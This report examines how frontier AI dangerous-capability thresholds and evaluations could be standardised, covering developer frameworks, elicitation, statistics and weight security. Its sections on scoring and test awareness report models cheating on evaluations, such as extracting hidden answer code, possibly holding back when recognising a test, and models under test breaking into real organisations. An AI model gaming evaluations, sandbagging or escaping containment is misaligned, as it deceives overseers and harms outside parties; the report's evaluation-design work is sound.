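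A compute threshold also becomes outdated as training grows more efficient. Suppose that each year developers learn to train an equally capable model with a third of the compute. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. In a little over two years, a developer could reach it without crossing even the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵. The true rate is uncertain, although Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same threefold figure in a worked example.

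Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would only let the Commerce Department raise it. The department would review the Act's thresholds at least every two years and take algorithmic efficiency into account. Raising them makes sense if models trained with just over 10²⁶ operations turn out to be harmless. But if somebody trains a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

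OpenAI's recent releases show how quickly a worrying capability can get cheaper. On 1 September 2026, the company placed its Astra model at Critical, the higher of its two danger levels for cyberattacks. By late October, a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had met the same threshold, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI says Terra matches Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token (a token is a short chunk of text). Prices depend on running costs and commercial choices as well as training, so the price difference doesn't measure training efficiency, but it suggests that such capabilities won't be limited to expensive models for long.

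Some people want to replace compute with a measure closer to ability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token of a text. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, and wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until their AI monitoring methods improve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute", because much recent progress comes from efficiency.

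Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict, so they would look closer to the limit than they are. Scoring per character on the same text should fix that. But a perplexity score doesn't show whether a model is better at biology or at hacking. Like compute, it could help decide which models need testing, but an evaluator would still have to do the tests.

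### What developers count as dangerous

According to METR, the dangers that developers' policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Fewer policies cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it, and those that do describe it in very different ways.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

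The table uses OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and the Google DeepMind framework that METR compared in December 2025.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High: helps a novice create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological threat without human intervention | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon of catastrophic potential. CB-2: replaces the rare expertise needed to develop a new one | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
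| Cyberattacks | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal | No level in its main policy; tiers in a separate compliance framework | A level for misuse in cyberattacks |
| Automated AI research | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable assistant | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers at a comparable cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Levels for machine-learning research |
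| Loss of control | No level; safety reviews instead | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely | Levels for misalignment |

Anthropic's CB-2 is the most carefully specified of the biology thresholds, so evaluators can see its assumptions even if they disagree with them. It concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if the team can use it to design and deploy a weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline for this comparison is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

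The wording also changes over time within a single company. Anthropic's 2025 policy covered radiological and nuclear weapons too, and its upper threshold concerned help for moderately resourced state programmes. Two Anthropic verdicts issued a year apart may therefore be based on different thresholds.

For automated AI research, Anthropic would count progress as doubled if one year brought as much as two normal years. In its worked example, a normal year triples both hardware and efficiency, multiplying effective computing by nine. A doubled year would multiply it by 81 (nine times nine). Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must also plausibly explain much of the change. No evaluator could establish this by testing a model for a few weeks, because it would need the company's records over several generations of models. OpenAI's comparison with a research assistant also depends on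 what happens inside the company.

Loss of control is even harder to define. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how people use the model, because a model can do much more damage if a company relies on it and gives it access to sensitive systems. The same model might cross the threshold at Anthropic, where it could influence the training of its successors, but stay below it at a small firm that uses it to answer email. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) instead describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to public release. The Meta policy that METR compared in 2025 did not cover loss of control, but Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now does.

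### Comparing two verdicts

OpenAI's finding that Astra is Critical in cyber is based on what the model can do with the right tools and no person guiding each step, regardless of what attackers could already do without it. Whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 meets CB-1 depends on how much the model helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon, compared with what they could do without it. Anthropic specifies this baseline for CB-2 but not for CB-1.

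Readers can't conclude that Astra is the more dangerous model just because Critical is the upper of OpenAI's two levels and CB-1 is the lower of Anthropic's. They would need to know how likely each kind of attack is, how many people it might kill and how well the safeguards work, and neither verdict includes that information.

OpenAI's High level in biology looks like a closer match for CB-1, but OpenAI's definition covers *creating* a known threat, while Anthropic's covers obtaining and *deploying* a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A model that helped a novice make a small quantity of a known toxin, but not spread it, could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, acknowledges that evaluators, lacking technical standards, also design their studies differently, which makes the results difficult to compare.

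*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

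These grades need some care because the study scored written commitments rather than what companies do, several companies have since rewritten their policies, and the benchmark came from earlier work that some of the same researchers had helped write. The more useful result is that a hypothetical company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, with 75% on governance (who makes decisions and who checks them) but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds. Developers could improve their governance a lot by copying one another, but copying won't give them good thresholds if none of them has written any.

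### The "cannot rule out" rule

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Although OpenAI had not shown that the model had them, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that, after further tests, the company believed the model did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, its precautions would have started 25 days later.

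The two announcements reflect different burdens of proof. One rule imposes extra duties when somebody shows that a model is dangerous, while the other imposes them unless somebody shows that it is not. The choice matters most when evidence is thin, as it usually is for new models.

Suppose a model fails all 20 of its independent attempts at a simulated attack. A rule that requires proof of danger would not trigger heavier scrutiny, but a rule that requires evaluators to exclude danger might. A model that succeeds 14% of the time would still fail 20 times in a row about one time in twenty, so the evaluator cannot exclude a success rate that high at the usual 95% confidence. Excluding a 5% rate would take 59 straight failures. Excluding a 1% rate, which would be enough for an attacker who can run the model thousands of times, would take 299.

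Under this rule, a poorly tested model gets the same verdict as a borderline one. A rushed evaluator can rule out very little, and if every new model gets the verdict "cannot rule out", the threshold no longer separates models that need more scrutiny from those that don't. A standard should therefore state what the developer has to rule out and with how much confidence.

A developer might sometimes reasonably treat a model as having reached a capability threshold without first establishing that it has. In December 2025, OpenAI planned for each new model as though it could reach High in cyber, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). One of its models had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August, and another scored 76% in November. With progress that fast, preparing safeguards in advance was probably less work than arguing about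 each model. The same assumption would be much more burdensome at Critical, where OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

### The parts of a usable threshold

For two evaluators to reach the same verdict on the same model, a common threshold has to settle seven things.

A capability threshold needs to specify a threat actor's skills, money and time, because a model that is useless to a professor may be very useful to a student. It also needs to specify a task with a clear end point. "Developing a weapon" might mean finding instructions, producing a small sample or successfully releasing an agent, and a model may help with some of these stages much more than others.

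The baseline is what the same people could do without the model. Companies' baselines for biology range from the tools of 2021 to the best AI models of 2023. If a developer compares its new model with rival models on sale, each release can appear to add little risk even as the total risk grows. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry's standards slip. Comparing every new model with the tools available on one fixed date avoids this problem.

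The threshold then has to quantify how much the model helps, because "meaningful", "significant" and "substantial" could each describe help that lets a person finish a week sooner or help that lets them succeed where they would certainly have failed.

Whether a model crosses a threshold depends as much on how testers elicit its capabilities as on the model. The threshold should specify which version is tested (normally one that does not refuse requests), which tools it gets, and the minimum time skilled testers spend on it. It also needs a safety margin, because users will find better prompts and tools after the test ends. It should say who bears the burden of proof, so that everyone knows in advance what happens when the result is unclear.

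Google DeepMind's biology threshold, in the version METR quotes, covers a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift (extra help) leading to "additional expected harm at severe scale". A common version might read:

Suppose three people with biology degrees have $100,000 and six months to produce and release an agent on the official list. A model crosses this threshold if it raises their chance of success by at least ten percentage points, compared with similar teams that have the internet but no generative AI. Evaluators test a version of the model that does not refuse requests, using the best tools available, and spend at least as much effort on elicitation as the developer did. To allow for later improvements, extra duties apply unless the developer shows with 95% confidence that the increase is below five percentage points.

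The numbers are invented, and a real trial would use harmless substitutes. Experts would argue over every figure, but they could agree on the phrase "severe scale" without noticing that they meant quite different things by it.

A precise threshold also lets us estimate how large a direct test would need to be. Suppose 5% of teams succeed whether or not they have the model, and a trial finds no difference between the groups. For a one-sided test, each group needs roughly 2p(1 − p)(1.645 ÷ d)² teams, where p is the success rate and d is the increase to exclude. Excluding an increase of ten percentage points takes about 26 teams in each group. Excluding five points takes about 103, which means more than 600 people working for six months. No developer would do that before every release, so evaluators would have to use less demanding tests and argue that the scores predict success at the full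 task.

### Is it too early to fix common thresholds?

The main objection is that nobody understands the threats well enough to set the right threshold. A threshold based on scientific knowledge will flag harmless models if would-be attackers mostly lack practical laboratory skill, while one based on laboratory work could miss dangerous models if attackers mostly lack knowledge. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore relies on developers making a strong case that their models are safe, and concedes that organisations may differ greatly on what counts as a good case.

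Fixed categories can also narrow people's attention. Most companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already identified. An official list of thresholds could worsen this neglect if developers treated everything outside it as safe.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the FRONTIER Act partly because it would not write detailed technical standards into law. Instead, each IVO would propose its own tests and methods, and judge whether a developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, precautions meet that standard if they are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree about whether a model passes, especially if one expects it to cure diseases. A very useful model could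 also pass with a higher risk of disaster than a less useful one.

King's argument holds for statutes, where a legislature could take years to correct a mistake, but not for shared thresholds in a technical standard, which an expert body could correct much faster. The FRONTIER Act leaves room for such a standard, since it would require the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for assessments and allow it to consult expert panels on particular risks.

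Developers that set their own thresholds face the same uncertainty about threats. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all had to guess who might misuse their models and how much help from a model would matter. Their guesses differ, and each company has a commercial interest in the answer. With a common threshold, everyone could see the guess and outside experts could challenge it. The drawback is that a mistake would affect every developer at once, which is a good reason to let evaluators report dangers that the standard does not mention.

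How much certainty a threshold needs depends on what it triggers. A threshold that banned a model would need very strong evidence. If crossing it only means more testing and better safeguards, setting it somewhat too low wastes some money and a few weeks, while setting it too high could let a dangerous model through without enough scrutiny. It therefore makes sense to agree on rough thresholds now for weapons and cyberattacks. The threat actor, the baseline date and the burden of proof can come first, because settling them takes less new science than settling exactly how much help a model must give to cross the threshold. Cyber is probably the easiest place to begin, because evaluators can have a model attack a realistic simulated network, whereas nobody can safely test a whole biological attack. A common number for loss of control would be mostly guesswork, because developers do not yet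 agree on whether to measure the model or the way people use it.

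## What should a minimum dangerous-capability evaluation include?

Two evaluators could apply the same capability threshold to the same model and reach opposite verdicts if one chose easier tasks, gave the model more computing time or made fewer attempts. A standard that sets a threshold therefore also has to specify a minimum test.

Official guidance covers only part of such a test. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, released a draft guide called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Automated benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software marks. The draft was open for comment until the end of March and described its practices as preliminary and voluntary. Nine countries and the European Union then built on it in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which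 is aimed at outside evaluators.

The network's guide is sensible and specific, but it leaves out the interpretation of results, attempts to break safeguards, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. It also leaves most of the difficulties of testing AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) to other documents. Evaluators rely on these tests when a model might be dangerous. NIST's latest draft, from August, won't fill the gap. According to ANSI (2026), the American standards body, it gives organisations a method for designing their own assessments. That may suit a hospital choosing software, but customised tests are hard to compare.

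### The threat and the tasks

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and which of those steps an AI model could make easier. For Heron, the invented model, the cyber evaluator might assume a small criminal group that is already connected to a company's network and wants to control all of it. Without a threat model, a high score on a hacking quiz means little, because the evaluator hasn't specified which attack the knowledge would help with.

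The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common kinds of assessment. The first, which takes the fewest resources, compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests a skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as practical laboratory technique. A threat simulation reproduces a large part of an attack under safe conditions.

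The UK AI Security Institute built a cyberattack simulation called "The Last Ones". A model has to complete 32 steps in an artificial company network, from exploring it to taking it over. The institute estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the network has around 20 machines.

Evaluators usually begin with quick tests and move to more intensive ones if the results worry them. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. A surprising result leads to another week or two of manual work. A serious result leads to expert probing or trials with people, which can take several more weeks.

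Testing in tiers saves time, but a dangerous model that does badly on the quick test may never get the more intensive one. The institute says it does not yet know how often that happens. A standard would have to state which score triggers the next tier and set that score low enough to allow for misses. It should also require tests across each field, since the institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of cyber task.

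Evaluators need some tasks in common so that their results can be compared. But if developers know the tasks, they can train on them, deliberately or by accident. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on data hidden from their developers, starting with models that handle images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A dangerous-capability standard could likewise keep the shared tasks secret and let evaluators add their own.

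### The version under test

The AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints (saved states of a model in development) of Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of each other, and the later one did better. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that capability can jump in this way without a new release. An evaluator who tests an early checkpoint to save time therefore needs to repeat at least the most important tests on the final one.

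The same weights can also perform differently on different computers. A company may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, or limit how much text it can handle at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare a few early results with the developer's reported scores and investigate large differences.

A standard could require the developer to supply a digital fingerprint of the weights and a record of how it runs the model. Both evaluators would then know they had tested the same system.

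### How hard to try

Elicitation probably causes more disagreement than any other step, because an evaluator can always try a little harder. The AI Security Institute uses better prompts, software tools and further training, adjusts the model's settings, and tries to get around its safeguards. Even then, it does not claim to get close to what a determined attacker could achieve.

The institute's own results show how much the token budget matters. On its shorter cyber tasks, it lets a model process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When the institute removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth every time. On the 32-step network, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and thought performance would improve further with more.

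The institute keeps the cap low so that it can compare models over several years. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that the tests no longer measure the length of task they can complete. But a threshold concerns what a model can do for an attacker, who has no reason to respect the cap. A standard therefore needs two runs, one with fixed prompts, tools and budget for comparing models, and another in which evaluators get the best performance they can. For the second run, the standard could set a stopping rule as well as a minimum time, such as continuing until doubling the budget adds less than two percentage points to the success rate.

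If evaluators adjust their prompts until the model passes a particular set of tasks, the score may reflect those tasks more than general ability. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the tasks into three groups: a handful for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. With 200 tasks, an evaluator might use 5 to explore, 150 to tune and 45 for the reported score.

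Tuning on some tasks and testing on others is much harder with simulated networks. The AI Security Institute had only two in May 2026. Evaluators could tune on one and test on the other, but the result would then depend on a single network. It would help if several accredited evaluators shared the cost of building more.

### What people can do without the model

Human baselines show how hard a task is and what a model adds, but they are often less reliable than they look. The AI Security Institute timed human experts on just over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. For the six longest tasks, it had only a few timings. A standard should specify the skill, time, tools and pay of the people in the baseline, since a bored student and a motivated professional would perform very differently. An accreditor could commission one good baseline and let all evaluators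 use it.

For biology, the best comparison is a trial that randomly assigns who gets the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that stood in for the process of building a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

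The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't show that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people finished in either group. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

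The trial also shows why a threshold has to specify whether it measures an increase in percentage points or as a ratio. A standard 95% interval calculated from the main result excludes an increase of more than about seven percentage points, so these models would pass a threshold of ten points. But the interval for the ratio between the groups runs up to 2.62, so the result can't rule out that they would fail a threshold of "doubles the chance of success". If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

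The trial supports only limited conclusions about later models. It used models available in mid-2025, with GPT-5 arriving only partway through, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier. Some of the difficulties may last. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. Better models and more experienced users might quickly overcome other difficulties. In one task the models often gave wrong technical details, and 40% of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work.

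By mid-2025, the best models were beating experts on written biology tests, yet novices who used them in the trial did not complete the laboratory work significantly more often. An evaluator who judges how much a model helps novices directly from a high written score will therefore probably overstate the help. It would also be wrong to cite the trial as proof that a 2026 model is safe.

### Scoring, and models that cheat

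Software can mark tasks that have one right answer. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use another AI model with a detailed marking guide. The network recommends checking a sample of the model's marks against human judgements. A standard should specify the marking guide and the minimum agreement with human judgements, or two evaluators could give the same answer different scores.

Cheating is harder to handle. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe models in CAISI's tests that looked up answers online, or crashed a server instead of exploiting the specific flaw they were given. In one of CAISI's own cyber benchmarks, at least 4.8% of the recorded runs succeeded by cheating. The UK institute found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

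In June 2026, METR (2026) found that cheating could completely change its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

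| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a standard set a threshold at 24 hours, or three working days, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under METR's usual rule and above it under both alternatives. Its ranking would change too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts it about level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead.

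METR considered none of the three figures robust. Only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few disputed attempts can change the estimate substantially. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgement on the general trend and on other test scores OpenAI supplied.

It is not obvious how to score a test when the model cheats. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when evaluators want to measure a particular skill, because a model that cheats has not shown that it has that skill. In a cyber test, though, finding an unplanned way into a system may be exactly the ability that makes the model dangerous. A standard could require evaluators to list the forbidden actions in advance, block those they can, and report two results, one counting cheating as failure and the other counting it as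 success. If the two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the evaluator should repair the tasks and test again, or report that the result is inconclusive.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might follow rules more carefully than usual, or deliberately perform badly on a dangerous task, which would make a capability test misleading. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

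Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for comments about being tested, and the network advises them to report any they find. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The network calls measuring this unspoken awareness an open area of research, so a standard cannot simply require evaluators to rule it out.

A minimum evaluation could require some partial checks for whether a model is holding back. Evaluators could remove obvious signs of a test, such as artificial company names, and run some tasks both with and without them. They could also train a version of the model further on similar tasks. A sudden large improvement after a little training might mean that the model had been holding back, although it could also have learned something new.

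It is less clear how worried to be about current models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who doubts that test results generalise well, told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that today's models don't cheat in pursuit of a long-term goal beyond the task. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model behaves much better, METR would want to know whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection, which an ordinary pre-release test could not determine.

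### How many attempts are enough?

Results on the 32-step network show that a handful of attempts can establish little. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The later version completed it in 6 of 10.

Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it would complete the network in at least 50% of attempts. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run will sometimes succeed only three times in ten, just as a fair coin sometimes gives three heads in ten tosses. So although the earlier version scored below 50% and the later one did not, the earlier version may also have crossed the threshold.

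An exact 95% interval gives the range of long-run success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For k successes in n attempts, the lower limit is the rate at which the chance of getting k or more successes is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of getting k or fewer is 2.5%. The interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Both intervals include 50%, so neither result establishes whether the model's long-run success rate is above or below the 50% threshold.

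With only ten attempts, a model would have to succeed at least nine times to be clearly above 50%, or at most once to be clearly below it. If the earlier version kept succeeding 30% of the time, the whole interval would be below 50% after 30 attempts, with 9 successes. If the later version kept succeeding 60% of the time, it would take about 110 attempts, with 66 successes, for the whole interval to be above 50%.

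Those figures assume that the results match the long-run rate exactly, but an evaluator also has to plan for bad luck. The next table shows roughly how many attempts give an 80% chance of a clear result.

| Model's true success rate | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 20% or 80% | 20 |
| 30% or 70% | 50 |
| 40% or 60% | 200 |
| 45% or 55% | 800 |

At 100 million tokens each, 200 attempts could use 20 billion tokens. A standard could reasonably require 50 attempts and accept that models close to the threshold will get an unclear result. It should fix the number in advance, because an evaluator who stops as soon as the result looks good will be wrong more often than a 95% confidence level allows.

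Counting completed steps would get more information from each attempt. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, so even its failed attempts usually got far. But if an attacker needs all 32, it's unclear what that average means for risk unless the threat model explains what damage the attacker could do after completing only some of them.

More attempts on one network also can't show how the model would do on another. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, recommend statistical models that separate the sources of variation in test results and estimate how hard each item is. This could stop evaluators from treating 200 attempts at one task as 200 different tasks. It would work much better with a dozen networks than with two.

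### From a score to a threshold

Neither version of Mythos Preview would cross the threshold if evaluators had to show that its success rate was at least 50%, but both would if evaluators had to rule out a rate that high. The ten attempts do not clearly show a difference between the versions, since two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes roughly a quarter of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from the institute's other network, which the earlier version could not complete and the later one completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

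A 50% threshold may also be too high. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time and an attacker can try five times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. In a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to work. A standard has to specify whether its threshold applies to a single attempt or to several.

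The simulated network has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The missing defenses make the simulation easier than many real attacks, while the limited token budget may make the model look weaker than it is, and nobody knows which error is larger.

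Evaluators can use real incidents to correct their tests. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is evidence that success against simulated networks can carry over to real ones. But a single incident does not provide a success rate, and Hugging Face is not a typical company.

An evaluator should therefore explain how a score relates to the threat model and give evidence for that connection. For cyber, the standard could require at least one network with working defences, and the institute has said it plans to build such networks. For biology, evaluators could occasionally repeat human trials and check whether cheaper tests predict the results. Until someone does this, a biology score is better evidence that a model needs closer study than that it has crossed a threshold defined by real-world harm.

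### What the report should contain

The AI Security Institute writes much of its report before it receives the model. Its staff agree on the tasks, the baselines, the scoring rules and the kind of headline claim they expect to make. This practice, called preregistration, makes it harder for an evaluator to change the rules after seeing the results, and it saves time when a release is close. Accredited evaluators could file these plans with the accreditor and explain any later changes.

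The report needs enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the work. The network recommends keeping complete records of what the model received and produced, its exact version, the settings and the test code. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) adds that replication may require a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, which are often hard to obtain. Some records would help attackers, so the accreditor may need access to material withheld from the public.

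Readers also need to know what could have influenced the evaluator. Some evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which they answer questions about test conditions and their conflicts of interest. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

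For the later version of Mythos Preview, a fair summary against the imaginary threshold might read: "This checkpoint completed a 32-step attack on one undefended network in 6 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 26% to 88%. The test does not show whether the rate is at least 50%, and it did not measure performance against active defenders."

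## What security should developers and evaluators have to prove?

An evaluator that asks a model to attack a simulated network has to make sure the model attacks nothing else. In 2026 several testers failed to do this, and models under test broke into real organisations. Until then, most work on AI security had focused on the risk of someone stealing a model's weights.

A developer can be good at preventing theft of a model's weights and bad at containment, which means keeping the model inside its test environment. A model with an internet connection can do damage even if its weights stay in place. Evaluators must also protect the sensitive material they hold: passwords and keys to unreleased models, test material that could help an attacker, and developers' trade secrets. A common standard needs separate requirements for theft prevention, containment, and evaluators' own security, since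 evidence about one is a poor guide to the others.

### Protecting the weights

A developer can withdraw a product or repair its safeguards, but it can't recall stolen model weights. The usual scale for judging protection against theft comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, they identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They defined five security levels based on which attackers a system could probably stop.

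| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

SL5 is extremely demanding. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, describes attackers with the resources of a state and expertise years ahead of anything public.

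Each level describes a result, so a developer can't reach SL3 just by buying the right equipment. It has to show that its defences work together. For example, it might limit how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights of Heron, the invented model, fill two terabytes and only ten gigabytes a day can leave, copying them over the network would take 200 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

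A developer's security level can also fall even if its defences stay the same. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources. Defences that stopped a criminal syndicate in 2024 may not stop one in 2027, so a security verdict needs an expiry date.

Developers use the scale unevenly. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends roughly SL2 for its weapons and cyber thresholds, SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it. OpenAI attaches its own security requirements to its High and Critical levels. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes the goal of preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. This covers more than RAND's levels, which concern theft, but a goal is a weaker commitment than a required level. The EU's Code of Practice tells signatories to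 state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, but doesn't use RAND's levels.

### Starting before the threshold

The required security level should rise with a model's capabilities, because a more dangerous model attracts more capable thieves and can do more harm if stolen. A common standard might require SL2 for every frontier model, SL3 at the lower threshold for weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 at the upper one. Google DeepMind's SL2 level looks low for a model that could help make a biological weapon, because SL2 is not designed to stop a dishonest employee.

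Security upgrades take longer than evaluations. In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The work therefore took roughly two or three months, even though Anthropic gave it priority over nearly everything else. Anthropic does not claim to have reached a particular RAND level. By comparison, OpenAI took 25 days to settle whether Astra was Critical in cyber.

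If a developer waits for the evaluator's verdict before strengthening its security, a dangerous model could sit behind inadequate defences for weeks or months. Delaying the release doesn't help much, because a thief can steal the weights as soon as training produces them.

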